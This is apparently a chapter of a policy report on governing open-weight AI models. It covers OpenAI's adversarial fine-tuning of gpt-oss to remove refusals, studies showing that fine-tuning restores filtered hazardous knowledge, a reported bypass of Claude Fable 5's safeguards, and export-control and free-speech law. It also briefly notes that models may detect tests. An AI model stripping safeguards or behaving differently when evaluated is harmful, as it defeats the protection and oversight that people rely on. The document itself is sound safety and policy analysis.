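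Amendments known as the AI Omnibus have changed other parts of the Act. They postpone the rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Yicai. They also ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, with effect from 2 December 2026. That ban addresses the kind of abuse that followed Stable Diffusion 1.5, and it depends on what a system produces, not on its training compute. The open-source exemption was still in place in August 2026, according to Cooley.

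In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The provider of a closed model could obey such an order by shutting off access in the EU. With Egret, obeying would achieve little more than Runway's deletion of Stable Diffusion 1.5 did. These rules give the Commission power over providers, so it isn't clear that the order would bind an independent host or people who had already downloaded the weights.

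The Commission has a better opportunity to act before a model is published. A provider has to notify it when a model is going to cross the threshold, and officials can evaluate models before release (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). They could use that time to check whether the developer had tested a version with the refusals removed, and order changes if it hadn't. It is doubtful that they can do this quickly enough, since the evaluation unit had 36 staff when the enforcement powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

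## OpenAI's gpt-oss and testing before publication

OpenAI voluntarily tested what its open-weight language model gpt-oss-120b could do without refusals, a year before the European Commission gained the power to evaluate models. It trained private copies to be as dangerous as it could make them and compared the results with its own capability threshold. The copies did not reach the threshold, and on 5 August 2025 OpenAI published the original weights, along with a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b.

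A law based on training compute probably wouldn't have required the test. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the larger model took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. If the chips ran at about a third of their rated speed, training used roughly 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a fortieth of the threshold in the three American state laws.

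### How OpenAI attacked its own model

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) explain why OpenAI did this in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Developers of earlier open-weight models had reported how often their models refused unsafe requests, but those rates describe only the released version, which a determined attacker would change first. The OpenAI team imagined an attacker who had skilled engineers, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but couldn't train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. The team then played that attacker, using OpenAI's best training methods.

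OpenAI first made a version of gpt-oss that almost never refused requests and was otherwise about as capable as the original. It then trained one copy further in biology, with access to a web browser, and another in hacking. OpenAI kept these versions private.

The threshold came from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere. The framework also covers AI that improves itself, but the team left this out of the attack because gpt-oss was far from the threshold and a little fine-tuning was unlikely to change that.

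For comparison, the team used o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below High, and three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The biology tests also had human scores to compare with:

| Subject of the test | Human score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions about creating a biological threat | 20% (experts) | Above |
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 40% (average) | Above |
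| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | 80% (consensus of experts) | Below |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% (consensus of experts) | Below |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% (expert at the 80th percentile) | Below |

The fine-tuned model was strong on written knowledge and weaker at working out why an experiment had failed. In the paper, o3 beat it on every internal biology test except the one on practical knowledge, where the fine-tuned model scored one point higher. In the model card, which uses the final release version, o3 also scored higher on that test. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, ran four more tests, on which the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average.

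The hacking version did worse, scoring three percentage points below o3 on professional-level competition puzzles in which the player breaks into a program to find a hidden string. OpenAI also built five simulated networks in which a model had to carry out a whole attack, and every model scored zero without hints.

Fine-tuning had little effect on hacking because the original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The model mostly failed for general reasons, such as losing track of time, misusing tools or giving up too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker looking for flaws in downloaded code could make that many attempts, but one attacking a live system would risk detection.

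OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that neither version had reached High.

### A baseline that moved during the test

OpenAI also asked how much gpt-oss would add to the biological abilities of existing open-weight models. In its assessment, SecureBio treated R1-0528 as the strongest open-weight model available. The fine-tuned gpt-oss generally outperformed R1-0528. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out before OpenAI had finished, and both were competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss. OpenAI concluded that publishing its model wouldn't significantly advance what open-weight models could do.

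If anything, the comparison exaggerated the relative danger of gpt-oss. OpenAI hadn't fine-tuned the rival models, so it compared the most dangerous version of its own model with ordinary versions of the others.

Even so, the added risk of gpt-oss shrank within weeks, although gpt-oss hadn't changed. Wallace and colleagues recognise that small increases in risk can add up, and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well as added risk.

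### What outside reviewers changed

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to examine its method: SecureBio, the AI evaluation group METR, and the researcher Daniel Kang. They received an early draft of the paper, unpublished details of the training data and testing, and an hour to question the team.

The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked as urgent. It trained the biology version further on finding errors in laboratory procedures, and added the test on unpublished procedures, whose answers the model couldn't have seen in training. It also replaced an outdated virology test and reported refusals separately from other failures. These changes made the simulated attacker stronger and the results easier to interpret.

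OpenAI rejected three urgent recommendations. One was to run every evaluation with more elaborate agent software, which lets a model make several attempts and choose the best. OpenAI had partly tried this and expected little benefit from doing more. Another was to drop the test on published procedures from the threshold because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept the test, saying nothing else gave the same information.

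### Why the modified model is the one to test

The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on the written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the experts. A regulator who saw only the released version's score would learn that the refusals worked, but almost nothing about what people could do with the weights.

Testing only the released version could become more misleading as models improve. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that larger models show a wider gap in dangerous ability between versions with and without safeguards. They want developers to estimate this gap before training, while they can still change the model's size or training data.

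OpenAI's threshold is about novices, but its simulated attacker was an expert with a large budget. These choices are consistent because novices can use models that experts have modified. Tse and colleagues divide potential attackers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and well-resourced groups comparable to an AI developer's own staff. An ordinary user can't fine-tune a large model, but a professional team can do it once and upload the result for everyone else. The test therefore has to assume that an expert modifies the model and that a novice needs its help.

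This is one reason why the same threshold can bind an open-weight model earlier than a closed one. Another is time. Suppose Heron's developer uses a 100-point test of how much a model helps a novice attack a hospital network, and considers anything above 60 dangerous:

| Version of Heron | Score |
|---|---|
| As trained, with refusals | 5 |
| Refusals removed | 48 |
| Fine-tuned for hacking | 56 |
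| Fine-tuned for hacking, with the better tools expected in two years | 64 |

If Heron is closed, its developer can sell access now, watch the accounts, test again when better tools appear, and tighten access if the score passes 60. If Heron is open, the copies people download today will still exist in two years, so the developer has to allow for the extra eight points before publishing. That lowers its limit for the fine-tuned model from 60 to 52, and Heron is over that limit. The eight points are a forecast, though, and a developer that is eager to publish will be tempted to forecast a smaller increase.

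Tse and colleagues add that the right threshold depends on how well society can defend itself. If companies that make DNA to order screened every request for dangerous sequences, for example, a model with a given level of biological knowledge would do less harm. A regulator could raise the threshold, but only once the defences are working.

### What a test before release can miss

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. A fine-tuned model that succeeds at an attack has the ability to carry it out, but one that fails may also have that ability if the testers haven't found the right way to bring it out.

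The most obvious gap is that someone may find better methods after the tests are done. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was small and patchy. It covered code-breaking puzzles well but contained no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws. Someone with better data could train the same weights again in 2027, and OpenAI could not stop them.

New tools could also make gpt-oss better at hacking. The team gave its models a browser and a command line, but other researchers have got better results from systems that track progress and divide the work among several agents. Such systems might help gpt-oss a good deal, because it failed at hacking mostly through poor time management and clumsy use of tools. OpenAI did try some simpler improvements, such as having the model choose the best of several possible next steps, and none added more than four percentage points,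 which is some reassurance about the methods of 2025.

Testers can also underestimate a model's capabilities. Most of the biology tests use harmless tasks that resemble steps in making a weapon, and a model's score on these may be a poor guide to its performance on the real steps. Some hacking scores had error margins of several percentage points, which matters when the gap to o3 is only three points. OpenAI describes its hacking results as probably a lower bound. Test results can also be wrong when a model can tell a test from real use.

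Closed models have the same problems, but their developers can respond to a mistake. Zhang notes that in February 2026, even after extensive testing, Anthropic couldn't confidently rule out that its closed model Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction, but Anthropic can monitor the accounts that use the model. A developer of open weights with the same inconclusive result would have to decide whether to publish, and a rule that forbids publication only when danger has been proved would let it publish.

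Zhang suggests that developers describe the attacker before testing starts, under six headings: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Medical researchers do something similar when they register a trial's analysis in advance. Describing the attacker first would stop a developer from choosing a weak one after seeing the results, and would let outsiders compare different developers' claims. It wouldn't make the tests more sensitive.

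Tse and colleagues recommend new tests whenever a model's training, tools or mode of release changes materially. But after publication, people outside the developer make most of the changes. Casper and colleagues note that modified models are so numerous and varied that it is hard to evaluate them all, and that tests involving further fine-tuning are especially expensive. Testers can still warn defenders about a model after it is published, as government testers have tried to do with the Chinese model Kimi K3.

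### Who decides

OpenAI set the threshold, designed the attack used to test the model, assessed the results and decided to release it. Outside reviewers could criticise its method but had no power to delay the release.

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that such decisions rest entirely on the developer's judgement. They say OpenAI's approach seems sensible, but that the company measured gpt-oss against a standard that keeps changing, under its own framework and without external oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. Hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the safeguards removed have also appeared, as OpenAI's test had assumed they would.

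OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing enough for outsiders to find weaknesses in its method, and for listing the urgent advice it had rejected. But a company that sets its own threshold can also change it, and it has the most to gain from publishing the model. The American state laws also let developers choose their own thresholds.

A legislature could take some of these decisions away from the developer, either by defining the dangerous level of ability itself or by letting the developer define it and having an independent party run the tests. Proposals in Washington in 2026 to make testing mandatory raise the same choice. OpenAI could afford to simulate an attacker with a million-dollar budget, but a small developer or a university couldn't. A law could therefore require every developer above some low threshold to test a version of its model that doesn't refuse requests, and require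 the full simulated attack only for models that do well on that cheaper test.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A test like OpenAI's starts by removing the model's safeguards and takes place while the developer can still decide not to publish. It therefore avoids the common objection that testing open-weight models is pointless because anyone can strip out the safeguards. That objection is a good argument against relying on tests of the safeguarded version.

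The objection also assumes that every safeguard can be removed as easily as refusals can. Filtering the training data is meant to last longer, but its results vary. OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's data for hazardous material and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets, but Wallace and colleagues found little sign that the halving had any effect. The model did about as well at biology as its general ability would predict. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports a clearer result from an experiment at Anthropic, in which filtering cut by a third a model's advantage over random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge, while preserving its useful abilities.

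In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the most extensive test of whether the effects of filtering last. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, first removing documents related to biological threats from the training data for some of the models. The strictest filter removed 8–9% of the documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the training compute.

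The researchers measured the effect with questions on harmless biology related to weapons work. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46% on their original question set, so they removed questions that other models could guess without reading them. On the harder version of the test, which didn't list the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general abilities were unaffected.

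O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models whose safeguards had been added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid the other safeguards. This matters for open weights because many people who fine-tune a model don't intend to make it dangerous.

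The results have several limits:

- A second safeguard made it harder for filtered models to use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, but nothing withstood an attack that combined supplied information with fine-tuning.
- Filtering seems to work for precise knowledge and much less well for general tendencies, such as writing abusive text.
- The models were small and weaker than others of their size, and multiple-choice questions can't show whether someone could build a weapon.

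Resistance to 300 million tokens of training is resistance to about 0.06% of the amount of data used in the original training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the filtering would cost less than $100 in computing.

That estimate assumes the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues think getting the text may be the main obstacle, since the harmless research dataset they used and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make. A dataset of dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. Filtering may therefore stop someone with a little money and no expertise, but a state laboratory that already has the documents could train the knowledge back into the model.

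### Restoring knowledge in biological models

Scientists also train models on proteins or genomes instead of ordinary text. Developers usually publish the weights, and some have left viruses out of the training data as a precaution. This precaution is limited because most of the missing data is already public.

Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on data with and without viral proteins. Filtering these proteins out made the models worse at predicting the properties of viral proteins and left performance on other proteins largely intact. The effect grew with model size but was uneven, and at the largest size most of the loss came from a single family of viruses.

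Further training on the excluded data restored almost all of the lost performance. The hardest recovery cost about a dollar for a model with 150 million parameters and between $47 and $79 for one with 3 billion. If the cost rose in proportion to size from there, recovery for a model with 100 billion parameters would cost at most about $2,600, but this is only a guess because the study tested nothing larger than 3 billion.

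These figures measure performance on viral proteins in general, and nobody has a reliable way to convert them into a risk of harm. The study also used one family of models and trained each version only once. Still, it gives strong evidence that, for models of this size, filtering alone isn't a robust safeguard when the missing data is easy to get. Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the models or to the most dangerous data. Their results give some support to controlling data, because models that weren't trained on a family of viruses didn't become good at predicting its proteins from training on other families.

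Evo 2's developers took this precaution with their published genome model, leaving viruses that infect plants, animals and other complex organisms out of its training data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) describes tests of whether fine-tuning can restore what they left out. In separate work that Maiwald and colleagues cite, researchers found that fine-tuning on the excluded viruses improved some of Evo 2's potentially dangerous abilities. Because no unfiltered Evo 2 exists for comparison, it isn't clear how much of the lost ability they recovered.

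### Knowledge in removable parts

Filtering produces one model with a fixed gap in its knowledge, so a developer that wanted to offer virology knowledge only to a vetted laboratory would have to train two models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes a cheaper method, which the research company AE Studio developed with Anthropic. The method adds a small module to the model for each dangerous subject and steers what the model learns about that subject into the module. Deleting the module then removes most of that knowledge.

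They tried this on a model with 800 million parameters and four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised kind of programming. Each module can be kept or deleted, so one training run gives 16 possible versions. Deleting a module worked nearly as well as leaving the subject out of training, and the remaining model resisted malicious fine-tuning about as well as one trained without the subject. When a different method was used to try to erase knowledge after training, fine-tuning brought most of it back.

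A developer could use this to publish the weights without the dangerous modules and sell access to the full model through a service. AE Studio's newsletter *GRAM momentum edition* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has cited the research as a promising way to make open-weight models safer.

The method is far from ready for that use. Roland and colleagues tested models of up to 5 billion parameters and measured how well they predicted text, not what people could do with them. Larger models without a module fell further behind complete models of the same size, but they were still better at the missing subject than smaller models without the module. A large enough model could therefore cross a fixed capability threshold even after its developer had deleted the module.

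Anthropic warns in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to remove cleanly. Hacking is a likely example, because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same understanding as fixing one. If Heron's developer deleted a cybersecurity module before publishing the model, it would still have to fine-tune the remaining weights for hacking to see how much of the ability came back.

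## Export controls and what can be restricted after publication

OpenAI could have cancelled gpt-oss at any time during testing, but not after it uploaded the weights. Export law also has very little effect on a model once its weights are public. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export law to make Anthropic shut off two closed models worldwide. To restrict a model whose weights are already public, a government has to act against the companies that store it, run it, use it or supply the chips.

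### How export law treats published technology

The US Export Administration Regulations require a licence to send certain goods, software and technology abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces them. If an American company releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, the rules treat this as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export".

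Export controls don't apply to most technology and software that is "published", meaning that the public can get it and is free to pass it on. Library books and files on public websites both count. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* connects this exclusion to the First Amendment's protection of free access to information. The exclusion also makes practical sense, since a licence requirement can't keep a foreign buyer from something that anyone can download.

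The exclusion depends on how a developer releases a model, not on what the model can do. Heron's weights are unpublished while only vetted partners have them, so BIS could require a licence before a copy goes abroad. BIS would lose that power once the developer posted the weights publicly, even if tests had shown that Heron could break into hospital computer systems.

The Commerce Department could try to narrow the exclusion for published material, which it wrote as a regulation. It has already made exceptions for some encryption software and for files that a machine can use directly to make parts of a gun. A similar exception for dangerous weights might stop an American developer from uploading them, but it would invite a First Amendment lawsuit and would not affect copies that people already had.

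### The AI Diffusion rule

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the first American export controls on model weights. The controls were part of the AI Diffusion rule, which was mostly about advanced chips. According to BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), the rule was meant to keep advanced AI away from people who might use it for weapons, cyberattacks or mass surveillance, while letting allies have it.

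The control covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the threshold that California later adopted. The rule required a licence to send such weights abroad, but companies headquartered in the United States or a listed ally, such as Britain, Germany or Japan, could have deployed them without one anywhere except countries under an arms embargo. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that BIS would normally have refused a licence to send them to companies headquartered elsewhere. The control also covered some weights that companies produced abroad using American chips.

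BIS exempted three kinds of weights:

- Open weights were exempt, however much computation had gone into them.
- Closed models were exempt if they were less powerful than the most advanced open-weight model.
- Models derived from open weights were exempt unless the further training was very large. The limit was 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of what the most advanced open-weight model had taken, whichever was higher.

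Heron 2, trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, shows how these exemptions would have worked together. While it was closed, its developer would have needed a licence to send the weights to an Indian company. Publishing the weights would have ended that control. It would also have exempted other companies' closed models trained with less compute than Heron 2, because a more advanced model was now public. And a company could have sent its own modified version of Heron 2 anywhere if it had added no more than 5 × 10^25 FLOP of training, which is a quarter of the original amount and far more than it would take to train the model to attack computer networks.

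The exemption for weaker closed models applied the idea of marginal risk. A hostile government could download the best open-weight model, so denying it a weaker closed one would achieve little. But the exemption also meant that a single open-weight release, even by a Chinese company, could loosen the American controls for everyone.

According to ArentFox Schiff, BIS exempted open weights because published technology is outside the export rules. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* adds a political reason, the intense backlash against SB 1047 for including open models.

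*The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that the exclusion left most open-source AI development outside the controls. The rule was less contradictory than this suggests, because a government can't keep information from foreigners once it is public. But it did create an odd incentive to publish, since a developer that couldn't get a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer could lawfully have published them instead.

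The weight controls never took effect in practice. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation". BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The same firm's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* notes that BIS had not specified what would happen to the weight controls.

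### The order against Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work.

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could access either model, inside or outside the United States. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

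The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic protested in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the weakness was narrow and that applying this standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases. Anthropic later reported that several less capable models had found the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot, a Chinese company known for open-weight models. If so, the order withdrew a closed model over a capability that a foreign competitor's model already had.

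The letter's legal basis was weak. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter relied on a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies and on a rule about foreign military intelligence. That rule is tied to particular countries, such as China and Russia, and BIS had never used it to require a licence for all foreigners worldwide.

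It was also doubtful that using Fable 5 counted as an export. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had told companies that remote use of cloud software wasn't an export if it didn't involve transferring technology or source code. A Fable 5 user sends a prompt and receives an answer, but never sees the weights. The government might reply that a foreign company could obtain much of the technology indirectly by using the answers for distillation. *Harvard Law Review* points out that people can also reverse-engineer source code from a finished program, yet the rules don't treat giving that program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

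On 26 June the government let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change, as Bove reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier, a separate program that screens requests. It blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often than before. Anthropic promised the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious weaknesses, and staff and computing power for joint research.

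In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, argues that overly strict controls send buyers to foreign alternatives and encourage other countries to build them, as happened with satellites and encryption. With AI, the alternative might be an open-weight model that the United States cannot switch off. Reinsch doesn't think loose controls work either, because exports eventually leak to rivals.

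### The same order against open weights

If Anthropic had published the underlying model's weights on 9 June, the department's letter of 12 June would have had a legal problem, because the export rules don't cover published software. Even if the department had claimed some other authority, its letter would have come three days after publication. At gpt-oss-120b's rate of 3 million downloads a month, people would have downloaded the model about 300,000 times by then.

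If Anthropic had openly released the weights, it could have deleted its own upload, but that would have had as little effect as Runway's deletion of Stable Diffusion 1.5. It could not have made anyone use the new classifier. Amazon's technique would hardly have mattered, because people with the weights would have had easier ways around the safeguards.

The settlement also depended on Anthropic's control of the model, which let it offer better safeguards in return for permission to switch the model back on. If the weights had been published, Anthropic could only have offered to handle its next model differently.

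### Who a government can still bind

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), Khawam argues that developers lose control once they publish weights, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) is more hostile to export controls and wants the government to abandon those that fail, but it too looks to the firms that provide access to models. There are four main candidates:

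| Who | What a government could require | Who could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts | Remove the model and recognisable copies | People who already have the files or can get them from a foreign site |
| Cloud companies | Refuse to run the model and check who their customers are | People with their own hardware or a foreign cloud account |
| Business users | Keep the model out of their products and systems | Criminals and companies abroad |
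| Chip suppliers | Get a licence before exporting advanced chips | People who already have enough chips, or whose model needs few |

Hosts are the easiest to find and can act within hours. Removing a model from Hugging Face would make it harder for casual users to get. Removal would be less effective against modified versions, which hosts struggle to identify, and a Chinese site such as Alibaba's ModelScope could keep the original online. Export law is also a poor basis for an order to remove a model, since it doesn't cover published weights. For foreign models, the government might instead use its powers over imported communications technology.

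**Cloud companies** matter more as models get bigger. Egret has 500 billion weights. At one byte per weight, it takes up 500 gigabytes and needs at least seven data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Compressed to half a byte per weight, it needs at least four. Most people would have to rent those chips. But the smaller of OpenAI's two open models, gpt-oss-20b, takes up about 10 gigabytes at half a byte per weight, so people can run it on a good laptop without a cloud company.

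A cloud company that offers Egret as a ready-made service knows it is running Egret, but a company that rents out bare machines often doesn't know what its customers are running. The law would have to require the rental company to ask its customers or inspect their files, and customers with trade secrets would object to inspections.

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would let BIS regulate remote access to items under export control, which include advanced chips but not published weights. BIS could then stop a company in Beijing from renting American chips, but it couldn't use this power to stop everyone from running Egret.

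Business users would mostly obey a ban, because they have lawyers and something to lose. The ban could protect them from a model with hidden flaws, and the developer would lose customers. It would have little effect on extortionists. The security firm that downloaded Heron-Free to test its clients' networks would lose a useful tool that the person attacking those networks would still have.

Chip suppliers have no influence over a model that somebody is already running. Chip controls affect who can train the next model and how many copies people can run at once. American policy on chips has been inconsistent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) notes that in January 2026 new licensing again made it possible for Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China, just as Congress was becoming more interested in restricting cloud access to chips.

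Chip controls may encourage open releases. Webster (2026) observes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Chinese companies have too few chips to serve all their users while also training new models. A company that publishes its weights lets other people supply the hardware to run them.

### Banning models that fail a safety test

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, proposes enforcing a capability-based rule through model hosts and cloud providers. The government would test open and closed models alike and ban those that failed. Companies such as Hugging Face, Amazon, Google and Microsoft would have to stop distributing or running a banned model.

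The AI reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, thinks such a ban would stop only legitimate American users, because weights spread around the world in minutes and "bad actors abroad would simply download them". *Just Security* similarly argues that thieves and intermediaries would get around export controls on open models. It adds that the controls would end open access by forcing developers to check who their users were, and would do little about misuse by Americans.

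MacCarthy answers that governments ban guns and child abuse images even though some criminals get them anyway, and argues that a ban on dangerous models would drive them underground, where ordinary companies and users wouldn't want to go. MacCarthy accepts that US law can't easily reach hosts and users abroad, and proposes that the US cooperate with China and make safety tests a condition of selling to Americans.

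MacCarthy is probably right about casual misusers, many of whom would give up if the main sites removed a model. Losing access to the big American clouds would also hinder more serious attackers who wanted to use very large models. But MacCarthy goes too far in claiming that bad actors would need a platform or a cloud server. They could use a copy that someone had saved before the ban, and a professional gang could buy the seven chips that Egret needs.

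The comparison with abuse images is also limited because possessing those images is itself a crime, so there are no lawful users to protect. A model that can attack hospital networks can also help a hospital find its weak points, and a ban would deprive the hospital of that help. An American ban would hurt American defenders most, because they would obey it.

*Just Security* favors assessing each model before release and using the result to determine how the developer may release it. For example, a model that could help design biological weapons might go only to vetted researchers, with independent oversight of the developer's assessment. This would avoid the problem of recalling a published model if the developer complied. MacCarthy's ban would still be needed for models from developers that skipped the assessment, including foreign developers, but a ban works least well in those cases.

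### Are weights speech?

An American law that stopped a developer from publishing weights would probably face a court challenge. The First Amendment protects speech, and judges are especially suspicious of a "prior restraint", a rule that requires people to get the government's permission before they publish.

The nearest precedents come from the 1990s, when the US government used export controls to restrict encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government told him he needed a licence. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of federal appeal judges ruled that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint because programmers use source code to express ideas, though the judges stressed that not all software is necessarily expressive. The court later withdrew the ruling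 so that it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. *Bernstein* is therefore influential but not binding.

Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. It added that judges should consider what the code does when deciding how far the government may regulate it. In 2001, a third appeals court did the same with a program for unlocking DVDs. It agreed that the program was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order was aimed at what the program did.

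*Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) examines whether these protections extend to weights. The argument in favour is that weights carry information that researchers publish, build on and study to learn how models work, much as programmers read one another's code. Developers also make choices about how a model answers, and people run the model to read what it writes.

However, nobody can read Heron's weights the way a programmer reads source code. A training process produced them, and no person chose the individual numbers. They are closer to object code, the form of a program that a machine runs, and *Bernstein* did not decide whether object code is protected speech. Most people download the weights to run the model. Some lawyers therefore expect courts to protect the algorithms behind a model but not its weights.

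Even if weights are speech, the legality of a restriction would depend partly on its purpose. Courts might uphold a narrow rule against publishing models that can disable a hospital network, if the evidence of danger were strong, because the rule targets what the models do. They would apply a much stricter test to a rule against models that repeat Chinese propaganda, since it targets ideas. This favours a capability-based rule over a general ban on open weights, which would cover thousands of harmless models.

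Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. The classic protections come from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case on film censorship. The Court required the censor to decide within a short, fixed time. If the censor refused permission, it had to go to court, get a quick ruling and prove that the film was unprotected. In *Bernstein*, the judges objected that the encryption rules gave officials too much discretion, set no firm deadline and allowed no proper review by a court.

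If Heron 2's developer applied to publish its weights under a system like this, the agency might have 30 days to reply while the weights stayed private. To refuse, the agency would have to show a judge that Heron 2 met a written definition of danger, and it could use the developer's own tests to do so. The order against Anthropic had none of these features. It took effect at once, gave no details of the security concern and had no end date.

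The burden of proof is difficult to assign because tests can't show that a model is safe. A developer that has to prove safety might never be able to publish, but if the agency has to prove danger, the developer can publish whenever the results are inconclusive. One compromise would be to refuse any application without a serious test of the model with its safeguards removed, and then require the agency to prove danger from the results.

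Short deadlines and judicial review are a small burden compared with having a court strike down the whole licensing system, which could leave the government with no way to stop a dangerous release. Government lawyers might still argue that these *Freedman* protections are unnecessary. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a neutral permit system for events in a Chicago park didn't need them, and a licence based on hacking ability could be neutral in the same sense.

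### China's draft controls

American law can stop an American developer from publishing a model, but many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. The Chinese government can restrict those before they are published, while American bills such as Senator Josh Hawley's, which would ban the import of all Chinese models, could restrict them only afterwards.

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. As AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, the draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. New open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing process. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim of the controls was to prevent misuse. According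 to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

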